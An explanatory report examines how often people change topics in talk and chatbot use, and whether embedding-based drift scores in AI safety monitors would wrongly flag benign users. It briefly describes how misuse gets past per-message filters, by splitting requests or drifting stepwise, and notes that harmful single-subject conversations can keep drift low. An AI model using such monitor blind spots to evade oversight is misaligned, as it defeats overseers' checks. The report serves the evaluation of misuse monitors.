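# Normal topic changes in conversations between people and AI: how common they are and what happens when they are mistaken for misuse

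## What counts as a topic change, and why would a safety monitor look for one?

A topic change is a move from one subject to another during a conversation. People change topics with each other and with chatbots. Companies that run chatbots also run safety monitors, which are programs that check conversations for signs that someone is seeking help with something harmful. Some monitor designs treat a large change of subject as one of those signs, so it matters how often ordinary users do this.

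*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT, gives a typical example of a topic change. A user asks whether "lao sao zi" is a compliment in Chinese, then in the next message tells the chatbot to act as a professional maths teacher and asks for the equation of a circle in general form, starting from (x+4)² + (y−9)² = 144. In a second example, a user asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asks for PHP code for a web page that splits a shared cost among several people. Zhao and colleagues remark that users often change topics, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the logs, not a count.

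In this report, a *message* is one contribution by one party, and an *exchange* is a user message and the assistant's reply to it. Zhao and colleagues call an exchange a "turn", but people who study spoken conversation use "turn" for what one speaker says before the other takes over, so figures from the two fields need converting before comparison. A *thread* is everything in one chat window under one history, even if it covers several subjects. The example with the Chinese phrase and the circle is one thread with two subjects.

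The jump from Chinese to geometry is an *abrupt change*, or *pivot*, meaning that the first message on the new subject has no evident connection to what came before. In a *stepwise transition*, each contribution connects to the one before. The user could have made such a transition by asking how Chinese pupils address a teacher, then how Chinese schools teach geometry, and then for the equation of the circle. *Topic change* covers both kinds. *Topic* (Olguín, 2026), an entry in an encyclopedia of conversation research, makes the same distinction but calls the abrupt kind "disjunctive".

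A *new request* is a later user message that asks for something self-contained, on the same subject or another. The term is broader than "pivot", and researchers define it differently. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o compare follow-up messages in WildChat with the user's initial request. Their "new requests" include a move to a new topic, a substantial reformulation of the original request and any unrelated input. In the first of their three examples, a user says "hi" and then asks for a long poem about AI. In the second, a user asks for one sentence in Viennese dialect and then for a different one. Only the third example is a pivot, in which a user asks how to start a conversation with a girl and then asks to learn English.

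Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, apply a stricter test, which is whether the assistant could handle the message without seeing the earlier conversation. "Use t-SNE instead" fails because it makes sense only to someone who knows the user had asked for clustering code built on a different method. The circle question passes, and so would a second question about Chinese if the user wrote it out in full. A count of new requests under either definition is therefore at best a rough upper limit on the number of pivots.

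### The trouble with "topic"

Identifying a topic change requires being able to tell what a stretch of talk is about. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk line by line, have long doubted that this is possible. Schegloff's *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of “Coherence” in Talk-in-Interaction* (1990) lists several problems with topic as an analytic tool. The first is that analysts have trouble determining what the topic is "even in a single sentence", let alone across several, and more trouble defending their answer. Stepwise movement adds to the difficulty because each sentence may have a clear subject when read alone, while the passage as a whole gradually shifts from one thing to another and has no single subject.

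Schegloff also objects that focusing on topic treats all talk as talk *about* something and overlooks what people are *doing* with it. The main example in the paper is a 1974 telephone call between two teenagers, Bonnie and Jim. Bonnie asks for a favour, asks whether Jim's mother mentioned an earlier call, and then asks to borrow Jim's gun. Jim asks which gun and why it has to be a long one, and jokes that Bonnie is going to shoot her mother. The gun turns out to be for a pantomime Bonnie has to do in drama class, to a record called "Annie Get Your Gun". They discuss whether the whole school will watch and whether Bonnie is a good actress. Jim agrees about eighty lines of transcript after the request. The subject moves from guns to school drama and acting talent, but everything said between the request and Jim's answer helps to settle that one request.

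Olguín reprints a shorter case, from a 1968 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks. Someone who wants to rent a flat mentions a fourteen-year-old son, and the landlord says that is all right. The applicant adds that there is also a dog, and the landlord says sorry. Sons and dogs generally have little to do with each other, but here they belong together because the landlord might refuse the applicant over either.

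Schegloff stops short of calling topic analysis "fatally flawed or analytically hopeless", and others are more confident in it. Yang, in a thesis on telephone calls between relatives, friends and neighbours, argues that topic is an important organizing unit that speakers attend to both while they talk and when they look back on a conversation. Riou argues in *A Methodology for the Identification of Topic Transitions in Interaction* that analysts can reliably identify topic transitions by intuition if they take certain precautions.

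The first point matters less to a safety monitor than one might expect. Schegloff allows that an analyst may be able to judge some talk "on-topic" with the talk just before it without being able to say what the topic is. A monitor that compares messages needs only that weaker judgement. The objection about talk as action is more serious, because the talk about Jim's gun and the talk about the flat each hold together through what the speakers are trying to do, and a comparison of subject matter can miss that.

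### From messages to a drift score

Software compares subject matter by way of embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model called an encoder, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. One can think of the list as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

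cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It is divided by the bottom line, the lengths of the arrows multiplied together, so that only direction counts.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose the question about "lao sao zi" has the embedding (3, 4), a follow-up about when to use the phrase has (4, 3), and the circle question has (4, −3). Drawn as arrows from the origin, all three have length 5.

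- Phrase and follow-up: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96.
- Phrase and circle: (3×4 + 4×(−3)) / (5×5) = 0/25 = 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

The *drift score* is one minus the cosine similarity between an earlier point in the conversation and the current one. It ranges from 0 to 2, since a cosine ranges from −1 to 1. The follow-up has a drift of 0.04 from the opening question, and the circle has a drift of 1. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses this definition, comparing the user's declared intent at the start with a summary of the conversation so far.

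A *similarity heuristic* treats a drift score above a chosen threshold, or a sudden drop in similarity, as a sign of possible misuse. Mishra and colleagues, however, call drift a "weak but general indicator" and count it only together with other signals.

The measured drift depends heavily on which earlier message a rule compares against. Suppose four messages have arrows pointing at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, a stepwise transition. Each message has a cosine of about 0.87 with the one before, so a rule that compares neighbours finds a drift of 0.13 at each step and raises no alert. A rule that compares each message with the opening finds a drift of 1 by the fourth. Both rules detect a pivot, but only the second detects a gradual change, and it reacts the same way whether that change is harmful or harmless.

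Many encoders also crowd their arrows into a narrow cone, which makes unrelated texts score well above the textbook value of near 0. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. With an encoder called all-mpnet, 17.5% of the pairs reached a cosine of 0.8, while 84.5% did with another, gte-base. A rule that flags any drift above 0.2 would thus flag 82.5% of the pairs with the first encoder and 15.5% with the second. A threshold that suits one encoder may therefore be useless with another, but the ranking of pairs is still informative, because the encoders agreed fairly well with human raters about which pairs were more similar than others.

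Cosine similarity is still worth using. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders. On the ten encoders whose embeddings spread out evenly, no measure beat cosine by a usable margin. On the other nine, whose embeddings crowd together, measures that compare the rank order of the embeddings' entries did modestly better than cosine. Most of the encoders that developers fine-tune for comparing texts, and would likely use in a monitor, are in the evenly spread group.

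### Why look across messages at all

There is good reason to monitor whole conversations, because a filter that judges each message alone will pass a conversation that is unacceptable as a whole if every message in it is acceptable. Mishra and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which someone can split a request the assistant would refuse into parts that each look innocent, or begin with routine help and move in small steps towards something prohibited. In their definition of the problem, the conversation as a whole violates a policy and every exchange scores below the filter's threshold when scored alone, but a score that takes the history into account would cross its own threshold.

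Calculated misuse is only part of the concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with people in distress and people who may mean to hurt others. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* extends the point to patterns across separate conversations.

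So designers want a signal that spans messages, and drift is an obvious candidate. It takes little compute, needs no list of forbidden subjects, and rises when a conversation ends up far from where it began. But the need for such a signal does not establish that low similarity is the right one. OpenAI trains the model to interpret a request in light of what came before, which is different from measuring how far the request is from earlier messages. A harmful conversation can also stay on one subject. If someone asks for the pieces of a single dangerous procedure, the pieces may well resemble one another, and the drift score then stays lower than it does for the harmless maths question after the Chinese phrase.

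### Four rates

To judge any monitor one needs four quantities, which are easy to confuse because each is a share of something different.

- The *detection rate* is the share of truly harmful conversations that the monitor flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of benign conversations that it flags.
- The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that are truly harmful. It describes the traffic and has nothing to do with the monitor. OpenAI describes the cases that call for added caution as "much rarer" than the safe ones.
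- *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful. This is the figure that matters to a reviewer with a queue of flags, or to a user who has just received a warning.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had the chatbot Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after replying. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. Researchers often have to use another classifier's verdicts for comparison, as they did here, because nobody has a list of the truly harmful conversations. A false positive rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, not that 1% of flags are wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate of harm. The rarer real harm is, the larger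 the share of flags that fall on innocent people.

One line of algebra ties the four together. Let the odds of harm be the number of harmful conversations for each benign one. Then

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

If we treat the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct, a flag from the method that Zhang and colleagues describe multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 78. If a monitor instead flags pivots, and pivots are equally common in harmful and benign conversations, the ratio of the two rates is 1. A flag then does not change the odds, no matter how many harmful conversations the monitor catches.

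The false positive rate of a similarity heuristic therefore depends on how often people with no bad purpose switch between unrelated topics, such as a Chinese phrase and then a circle. A drop in similarity helps identify misuse only if ordinary users rarely produce one.

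## How do people change topics when they talk with each other?

Conversation analysts have studied how people change topics, mostly in recordings of telephone calls and talk among friends and relatives. Speakers do this in several ways, most of which either show the listener where the new topic came from or signal that it is new.

### Small steps

Harvey Sacks, the sociologist who gave the example of the landlord and the dog, held that the best way to change topic is a stepwise transition, in which nobody has to close one topic and open another. *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation* (Yang, 2019) includes a real case. Two women are discussing a friend's expensive new furniture, which arrived scuffed. One asks which shop it came from. The other confirms the name and adds that her late husband never liked the manager there, and the first replies that she used to teach the manager's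 stepson. Soon they are talking about the manager's marriage, and it is hard to identify the line where they stopped talking about the furniture.

Changing topic in steps is especially useful when a jump would be unkind. Someone who has just described an illness may take it badly if the listener replies with news of a holiday. Gail Jefferson's *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters* (1984) describes how people get from one to the other. Yang summarises the route in five steps, illustrated here with an invented telephone call between two friends, Ruth and Colin.

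1. The person with the trouble sums it up. Ruth says that her back is no better and she will just have to live with it.
2. The same person moves to a side matter. She adds that at least she has been sitting in the garden a lot.
3. The listener settles the talk on the side matter. Colin asks whether her roses are out yet.
4. The listener says something that belongs to the side matter but could also start a topic of its own. Colin says that his are, and that his sister took a bunch home on Sunday.
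5. The new topic arrives. They talk about what a good time Colin and his sister had.

Yang found the same five steps in calls that weren't about troubles. In one, a mother and daughter move from a hailstorm to the late spring flowers, then to manure for the roses, then to the return of Mark, who can mix more of it, and finally to the nuisance of getting up early to travel. Yang concludes from three such cases that the pattern fits topics of any kind. Three cases are enough to show that the pattern can occur outside talk about troubles, but too few to show how often it does.

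Yang also looked at how each step connects to the one before. Speakers repeat a word, use a pronoun for something already mentioned, leave out words that the listener can fill in, or name another member of the same class, as when snowdrops follow daffodils. When the mother says that she has a couple of daffodils out, the daughter answers "Oh I haven't". A person immediately understands that the daughter is talking about daffodils, but her reply doesn't mention them. If an encoder processes the reply alone, two closely connected contributions may therefore not have a high cosine similarity.

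### A word that sets off a new subject

Sometimes a word someone has just said reminds a speaker of something else. Colin mentions that his train from Leeds was late, and Ruth says, "Oh, Leeds! Did I tell you Sam's got a place at the university there?" Yang calls this a touched-off transition and groups it with the stepwise kind, because some link to the earlier talk remains. In similar examples from Sacks's lectures, talk about food going bad led to talk about lead poisoning from Mexican pottery, and the mention of a tiny dog led to talk about *Born Free*, a film about orphaned lion cubs.

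*Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation* (Riou, 2017) describes a conversation in which a phrase links one topic to the next. A man is telling his cousin how lonely it is to come home after twelve hours at work, now that he and his partner have split up. The cousin asks, "are you working twelve hours?", and after some prompting they talk about shifts. In another of Riou's recordings, a man at a computer is looking for an email provider when his partner says, "oh you know maybe if we could turn the spider plant around". The remark was prompted by something visible in the room, so someone with only the words would have to guess why the plant came up.

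### When the topic has run out

People also switch to unrelated topics, and they tend to do so when they have nothing more to say about the old one. Suppose Ruth says that the garden needs rain. Colin says, "Yes, it does." Ruth says, "Mm." Neither speaks for a second or two, and then Colin says, "I've started on the kitchen." Ruth is unlikely to find this strange, even though it has nothing to do with rain.

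Douglas Maynard found in *Placement of Topic Changes in Conversation* (1980) that topics often change when one speaker has finished and the other does not take over, which leaves a run of silences. As Olguín reports, Maynard also found topic changes after disagreements and after signs that the listener was not paying attention. Analysts call the fading of a topic "topic attrition". After the lapse, the speakers may revive the old topic instead of starting a new one.

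Speakers usually end a topic together. Howe (1991), in *Collaboration on Topic Change in Conversation*, found that they negotiate the ending over several contributions, using summary assessments ("well, it could be worse"), brief acknowledgements, repetition, laughter and pauses. West and Garcia reached a similar conclusion in *Conversational Shift Work*, a study of women and men who did not know each other. In most transitions, the speakers either changed the topic together or were dealing with one that had already lapsed, but in some, one speaker seemed to change the topic alone.

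### Starting without a link

*Topic Nomination and Topic Pursuit* (Button and Casey, 1985) identifies three places where a topic cannot easily develop from the one before: at the opening of a conversation, after the speakers have closed a topic, and after they have begun to say goodbye. A change of topic in these places is often abrupt, and the paper describes three ways to begin one.

With a *topic initial elicitor*, a speaker asks whether the other person has any news, without suggesting what it might be. When Ruth says, "So what's new with you?", Colin can bring up the kitchen, his job or nothing at all. An elicitor can therefore fail to produce a topic. In one of the recorded calls, Nancy asks Hyla what's doing, Hyla says "nothing", and Nancy tries again by asking about a particular event, whether Hyla didn't go to meet Grahame.

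Nancy's second attempt is an *itemised news inquiry*. The speaker names something they know a little about in the other person's life and invites that person to say more. Ruth might ask Colin, "Has your new cooker come?" Speakers can use these inquiries to get the latest on something in progress, ask after a known trouble ("How's your foot?"), or bring up a part of the person's life that is likely to have produced some news, such as a job at a restaurant. Colin could answer the cooker question with just a yes or no, but Ruth is asking for more, and he is likely to add that it came with a dent in the door.

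In a *news announcement*, the speaker offers a headline about something they know firsthand. Colin says, "I finally sold the car." Ruth says, "Did you?", which gives Colin the chance to tell the story. If Ruth says only "Mm", the topic may end there.

All three methods need the other person's cooperation. Button and Casey contrast them with a plain request for information, where the conversation can be expected to end once the question is answered. A parent calls a school to ask whether it will open that day, and the person who answers checks and says it will. The parent mentions that the bus seems to be late too, which could have become a topic, but the other person just says "Okay", and the two thank each other and hang up.

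### How speakers mark the break

Listeners assume by default that each remark is about the one before it, so a speaker who wants to say something unrelated has to cancel that assumption. To measure how speakers do this, Riou studied six fifteen-minute face-to-face conversations in American English between friends or relatives, with twelve speakers in all. Riou divided the talk into 2,606 units, each of which could have been a complete contribution, and judged that 212 began a new topic and 2,394 continued the current one.

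Questions made up 25% of the units that began a topic (52 of 212) and 8% of the others (191 of 2,394). Riou then took 450 units with sound good enough for pitch analysis (175 changes and 275 continuations) and checked each for three cues: whether it was a question, whether it began with a discourse marker, and whether it had an expanded pitch span. A discourse marker is a word or phrase such as "so", "well", "oh" or "anyway" that shows how the coming words fit with earlier ones. A unit had an expanded pitch span if the distance between its highest and lowest pitch was in the top quarter for that speaker. With the other two cues held constant, the odds of a topic change were 4.6 times as high when the unit was a question, 4.0 times as high when it had an expanded pitch span and 2.5 times as high when it began with a discourse marker.

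Speakers often combined the cues when they changed topic, and seldom did so otherwise.

| Number of cues in the unit | Units that change the topic | Units that continue it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 43% |
| One | 43% | 49% |
| Two or three | 40% | 8% |

A unit with two or three cues is thus five times as common among changes as among continuations. But the full set of recordings had about eleven continuations for every change. If the 450 units are typical of the rest, even a unit with this many cues is more likely to continue the topic than to change it. The cues help a listener who is also following the content, but they would be a poor way to detect topic changes by themselves.

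Some of the 17% without any of the three cues still had another kind of signal. In one conversation, a woman gasps loudly while her partner is speaking. He stops and asks, "what", and she says that their daughter asked her about Santa Claus that day. In another, after a lull, when a new topic was due, a speaker says that she went and saw some people's house the other night. Yang found similar changes in telephone calls. A mother and daughter finish talking about cushion covers, exchange a few words like "right" and "yes", and say nothing for 1.2 seconds. Then the mother asks, "Are you teaching this week?" She doesn't say "anyway" first, because the silence has already signaled the change of topic.

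Riou's count combines gradual and abrupt topic changes, and it includes returns to an earlier topic and moves to a new aspect of the same one. It therefore cannot show how often speakers mark abrupt changes. That share may well be higher than the overall figure, since speakers have less need to mark a change that is obviously linked to earlier talk.

*The use of interlocking multi-unit turns in topic shifts* examines 27 cases from 24 telephone calls in American and British English, with 26 participants. In each case, a speaker ends one topic and starts another, or returns to an interrupted one, without letting the other person speak in between. In one case, after a friend describes a terrible week, Shirley says, "I'm not surprised", takes an audible breath, and goes on, "Listen, something very very cute happened last night". The breath lasts 0.37 seconds and signals to the friend that more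 is coming. Shirley's pitch then rises from about 120 hertz to over 250 on "Listen". Other speakers restart with "well" or "but anyways", or by announcing that they are about to bring the listener up to date with their family. The study suggests that speakers combine so many signals because they are skipping the usual negotiation over a change of topic. The researchers picked the cases for having this format, so the sample doesn't show how common it is.

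"By the way" belongs with these expressions, but speakers use it to acknowledge that a remark is out of place. Olguín lists this "misplacement marking" as one way speakers set a stretch of talk apart from the current topic.

A listener may not accept a change of topic even when the speaker signals it. In one of Riou's conversations, two men are discussing DNA research when one says, with a "well" and a wide pitch span, that he hopes they use fractals. The other asks, "in biology research?", and the first man has to explain what fractals have to do with biology. A listener who cannot see the reason for a change of topic may ask for one, and the speaker is expected to have an answer.

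### What is left in typed chat

Chatbot users do change topic without warning. *Beyond Continuity* (2026), a paper on how language models handle such changes, describes them as routine in real conversations and notes that much work on multi-turn assistants assumes a single coherent topic. Explanations for why typed changes might come with less warning than spoken ones are inferred from the studies of speech.

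Typed text has no pitch, breaths or gasps. Of the topic changes Riou studied, 17% had no cue, 43% had a single cue, which may or may not have been pitch, and the rest had at least one cue made of words. So if someone typed out these changes, I roughly estimate that between 17% and 60% of them would have neither a discourse marker nor a question.

Some users no doubt still type words such as "anyway" when they change topics with an AI assistant. They also ask questions, but a question is a much weaker sign of a topic change here than in conversation between people. Questions stood out in Riou's recordings because only 8% of the units that continued a topic were questions. People mostly use an assistant to ask for things, so one would expect a question or a request from them whether or not the topic has changed.

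Two friends can let a topic fade through a few rounds of "yeah" and "mm", which tells them both that a new one would be welcome. An AI assistant rarely lets this happen. It answers at length and often offers to say more about the same subject, so a user who has had enough must leave the topic, usually while the assistant is still offering suggestions. However, when an assistant ends its reply by asking whether the user needs anything else, the question works much like a topic initial elicitor. If the user then asks about something unrelated, they are responding to an open invitation, even though the request has little similarity to their earlier messages.

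Much of what people do with an assistant also resembles the call to the school more than a chat between friends. The user wants a piece of information, gets it, and is done with that subject. On the telephone, the parent would hang up and ring the bus company, and nobody would consider that a change of topic because it is a separate call. In a chat window, both inquiries can end up in the same thread. The user who asked about a Chinese phrase and then about a circle may just have made two separate inquiries in one thread.

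Users have little need to be polite when they change the subject with an AI assistant. Friends often hold back something they want to mention until the conversation comes round to it, an observation that Olguín credits to Schegloff and Sacks. They do this partly because the other person has things to say and feelings that could be hurt. An assistant has no personal news or troubles that the user must move away from tactfully, and it will take up almost any subject at the first mention. It is also unlikely to ask how the new topic relates to the old one, so the user rarely has to explain the change. Nor can it normally see the user's surroundings. If the user notices a drooping spider plant, the next message may be about watering, and nothing earlier in the thread will explain it.

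These are reasons to expect unmarked topic changes from people with nothing to hide. They are based mainly on conversations between English-speaking friends and relatives, and habits differ between languages and groups of speakers. Some users also treat an assistant much like a person, and may mark their topic changes as they would with one. But anyone who expects a chat log to read like ordinary conversation is likely to find an unmarked change odder than it is, and may mistake the missing "by the way" for evasion.

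## How often do topics change in human conversation, and can observers or software agree where?

In the recordings of friends and relatives that Riou studied, a new topic began about every 25 seconds (212 in ninety minutes). Other researchers, who studied other speakers and counted topics differently, have found slower rates, down to about one new topic every two minutes. People who mark up the same conversation often disagree about where its topics change.

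### Three more counts

In *Topic Shifts in Couples' Conversations* (1983), Crow found that couples changed topic every 48 seconds on average. *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue* (Soni, Spillane and colleagues, 2022) cites this figure and also counts topic changes in 215 telephone calls from Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 recordings of Americans talking to strangers. Callers chose a subject from a list of about seventy, and an automatic operator connected them to someone else. They could leave the subject whenever they liked.

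Soni and colleagues found that a topic lasted 12 turns on average, or six exchanges. The average call had 96 turns, and most calls had between five and thirteen topic changes. Longer calls had more changes (correlation 0.74). The two callers seldom made the same number of changes, and in 62% of calls one person made at least two more than the other. A rule that flagged every topic change would flag most of these calls at least five times.

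The largest count of topic changes uses video calls. Reece, Cooney and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing an Interdisciplinary Science of Conversation*, describe CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 calls they recorded in 2020. They paired strangers in the United States and asked them to talk for at least 25 minutes about whatever they liked, as if they had just met at a social event. Schmidt, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of topic exploration in conversation*, took 200 of these calls, which averaged 32.5 minutes and 357 turns. They showed the transcripts, laid out like text messages on a phone, to people they had recruited online. Each person read one transcript, clicked wherever a new topic began and typed a few words to describe it. The final sample had 1,505 annotators, with three to eleven for each call.

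Some annotators marked many more topic changes than others. The "coarse" third each marked fewer than 17, and the "granular" third each marked more than 26. In a call of average length, 17 changes would be one every 115 seconds, or every 21 turns, and 26 would be one every 75 seconds, or every 14 turns.

| Count | Speakers | Time per topic change | Turns per topic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riou | Friends and relatives, face to face | 25 seconds | – |
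| Crow | Couples | 48 seconds | – |
| Soni and colleagues | Strangers, by telephone | About 66 seconds (estimate) | 12 |
| Schmidt and colleagues, middle third of annotators | Strangers, by video | 75 to 115 seconds | 14 to 21 |

The estimate for the telephone calls assumes that turns lasted about 5.5 seconds on average, as in CANDOR. The true figure is probably lower, because the Switchboard count includes one-word turns such as "okay", while the CANDOR transcripts leave out most of these.

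In the table, people who know each other change topics faster than strangers do. This may be because they know each other, or because the researchers defined a topic change differently. Riou counted a move to a new aspect of the same subject as a topic change. Soni and colleagues also drew fine distinctions, and their guidelines give the move from recycling to recycling programmes as an example. Schmidt and colleagues let their annotators decide what a new topic was, and the annotators couldn't hear the speakers' voices.

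Schmidt and colleagues also excluded readers who made fewer than seven marks or 40 or more. In an average call, 40 marks is one every 49 seconds, almost exactly Crow's rate for couples. So the excluded readers included some who found topic changes among strangers about as often as Crow found them among couples.

### Do observers agree on the places?

Schmidt and colleagues compared two people's marks on the same call using the *Jaccard coefficient*, which is the number of places both people marked divided by the number of places at least one of them marked. They counted two marks as the same place if they were within five turns of each other. The average coefficient was 0.293.

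If two annotators make 20 marks each and have 9 in common, they have marked 20 + 20 − 9 = 31 different places and agree on 9/31, or 0.29, of them. Fewer than half of each annotator's marks would appear in the other's transcript.

Some of this comes from how finely annotators divide topics. If one annotator makes 12 marks and another makes 30 that include all 12, the second has divided the topics further without contradicting the first. Their coefficient is still only 12/30, or 0.4.

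However, the coefficient does not correct for chance agreement, and five turns is a generous margin. If two people each placed 20 marks at random in a call of 357 turns, each mark would have about a 46% chance of falling within five turns of one of the other person's. That is roughly the share that match in the example above. An overlap of 0.293 is therefore weak evidence for the "meaningful consensus about major topic transitions" that Schmidt and colleagues see in their result. Better evidence that the marks are not random is that the wording of the conversation changes at the points people mark.

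*Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that does allow for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Soni and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.64. If each of them marks one turn in 12 as a topic change, they will agree on about 85% of turns by chance, because both leave most turns unmarked. A kappa of 0.64 then means they agree on 94.5% of turns. But in a call of 96 turns where each marks eight changes, they would have only about five in common.

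Soni and colleagues checked agreement on five calls, with perhaps forty topic changes, so another five calls could easily have given a rather different figure. Riou had a second person, who was not told which cues the study was about, mark two of the six conversations, and obtained a kappa of 0.73.

Older studies don't clearly support the expectation that annotators who share a set of guidelines will agree more than strangers given only a brief instruction. Black's *The Optimization of Conversational Coherence* reports that trained judges in two studies, one of them Crow's, agreed on between 48% and 85% of their divisions into topics, while untrained judges in two others agreed on more than 90%. These are plain percentages, so some of the agreement may be due to chance, and how much depends on how each study counted.

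For a safety monitor, it matters more whether observers can recognise a topic change. Lưu and Malamud (2020), in *Annotating Coherence Relations for Studying Topic Transitions in Social Talk*, looked for topic changes indirectly. They had linguistics students link each remark to an earlier one wherever they could, and treated the remaining remarks as candidates for a new topic.

In one of their conversations, a man complains that today's technology is soulless and feeds consumerism, and his friend asks, "Did you ever get into Tesla?" The final annotations don't connect this question to any earlier remark. But the friend means the inventor Nikola Tesla, and a reader could reasonably say the two men are still discussing technology. Across seven conversations, pairs of students chose the same earlier remark for 35% to 75% of remarks, depending on the conversation. Students who chose different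 earlier remarks still agreed that there was some connection, so they probably agreed about pivots more often than that.

### How far similarity falls at a boundary

Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether embeddings change at the places people marked. At every point in every call, they used a small encoder to embed the ten utterances before it as one text and the ten after it as another, then computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The similarity dropped sharply at the marked boundaries, for both coarse and granular annotators. The difference between the pairs at the boundaries and the fifteen pairs before each boundary was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

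However, similarity falls by only a few hundredths, judging by the graph's scale, which is marked from 0.34 to 0.40. On the drift score, neighbouring stretches of talk on the same topic are already about 0.6 apart, and a change of topic adds very little.

The result also depends on the length of the windows. With 15 utterances on each side, the difference was not significant (p = 0.48), and with 20 it narrowly missed the usual cutoff (p = 0.054). Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a longer window is more likely to contain another topic change, which is plausible because the middle third of their annotators marked a change every 14 to 21 turns. The designer of a monitor must also choose a window length, without knowing in advance how long the user's topics will last.

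Even a difference that shows up reliably on average can be nearly useless for judging a single case. In an invented example, window pairs within a topic have an average cosine of 0.39 and pairs that meet at a boundary average 0.36, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 200 pairs of each kind, the gap of 0.03 is three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose a program judges a single pair and reports a boundary if the cosine is below 0.375, halfway between the averages. It will catch 56% of the boundaries but also report one at 44% of the places where there is none. A report therefore multiplies the odds of a boundary by only 56/44, or about 1.3. If one turn in 17 begins a new topic, about 93% of the reports will be wrong. Collecting more conversations would make the estimates of the two averages more precise, but individual values would vary just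 as much.

Schmidt and colleagues found that calls resemble one another in roughly the first 5%, when people introduce themselves, and then vary much more in subject. A drift score that measures later talk against the opening would mostly compare it with introductions, and would probably be high in nearly every call.

### Programs that look for boundaries

Computer scientists call the task of dividing a conversation by subject *topic segmentation*. TextTiling, a classic method that Marti Hearst published in 1997, uses word counts instead of embeddings.

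1. Drop very common words such as "the", and cut the text into short runs of equal length, for instance 20 words.
2. At each gap between two runs, take a block of several runs before the gap and a block of the same size after it. Count how often each word occurs in each block.
3. Calculate the cosine of the two lists of counts. It is high if the blocks use the same words.
4. Give each gap a depth score. This is how far the cosine has fallen from the nearest peak on the left, plus how far it rises to the nearest peak on the right.
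5. Place a boundary wherever the depth score exceeds a cutoff, which depends on the average and spread of the depth scores in that text.

If the cosine at three neighbouring gaps is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and the outer two are peaks, the middle gap has a depth of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Because depth is relative to the surrounding text, TextTiling can work on a text whose similarity is low throughout, where a fixed threshold would raise an alert at every gap. But calculating depth requires the text after the gap. A monitor that has to judge a message on arrival can use only the drop from the peak before it.

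Hearst designed TextTiling for expository prose, where a writer repeats the important words. Speakers often don't repeat them. In Yang's recording, for example, the daughter answers a remark about daffodils with "Oh I haven't". Soni and colleagues tried TextTiling on their telephone calls, along with three programs that learn from examples.

They scored the programs on precision, recall and F1. Precision is again the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the detection rate, here the share of real changes that the program finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. Soni and colleagues calculated each score separately for changes and for continuations, and averaged the two.

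| Program | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| TextTiling | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| LightGBM | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Soni and colleagues highlight a precision of 91% in their summary, but this is of little use because the method that achieved it, LightGBM, almost never reported a topic change, though it was usually right when it did. LightGBM, which is based on decision trees, had an average recall of 0.50. A program that called every turn a continuation would have the same average, with a recall of 1 for continuations and 0 for changes. For its precision to be so high as well, LightGBM can have found only about 1% of the topic changes. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had the best F1, but its scores are still modest.

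Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, argues that such scores conflate whether a program puts its boundaries in the right places with whether it divides the talk as finely as the annotators did. In one example, the annotators marked a single boundary, where a customer moves from browsing to booking. Coen's program marked that boundary and three more between smaller steps. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/4, so its F1 is 0.40, though someone who wanted a finer division might prefer the program's version.

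Coen therefore has a program score every gap as a possible boundary, then separately sets a threshold that determines which ones to keep. Moving the threshold changed the results more than switching programs did.

Coen also placed as many boundaries at random as the annotators had used and compared them with those placed by a trained program. A boundary counted as correct if it was close to a real one.

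| Collection of dialogues | F1 of random boundaries | F1 of the trained program |
|---|---|---|
| DialSeg711 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| SuperDialseg | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| TIAGE | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Random placement of topic boundaries beat the trained program on two of the three collections. The comparison was not quite fair, because the random method was given the right number of boundaries and the program had to estimate it. When Coen compared methods at equal numbers of boundaries, the program did consistently better than the simple alternatives, so it had learned something about where topics change. But there was no single correct number of boundaries for it to learn. A similarity threshold tuned to find the topic changes in a set of conversations is therefore tuned to one group of annotators.

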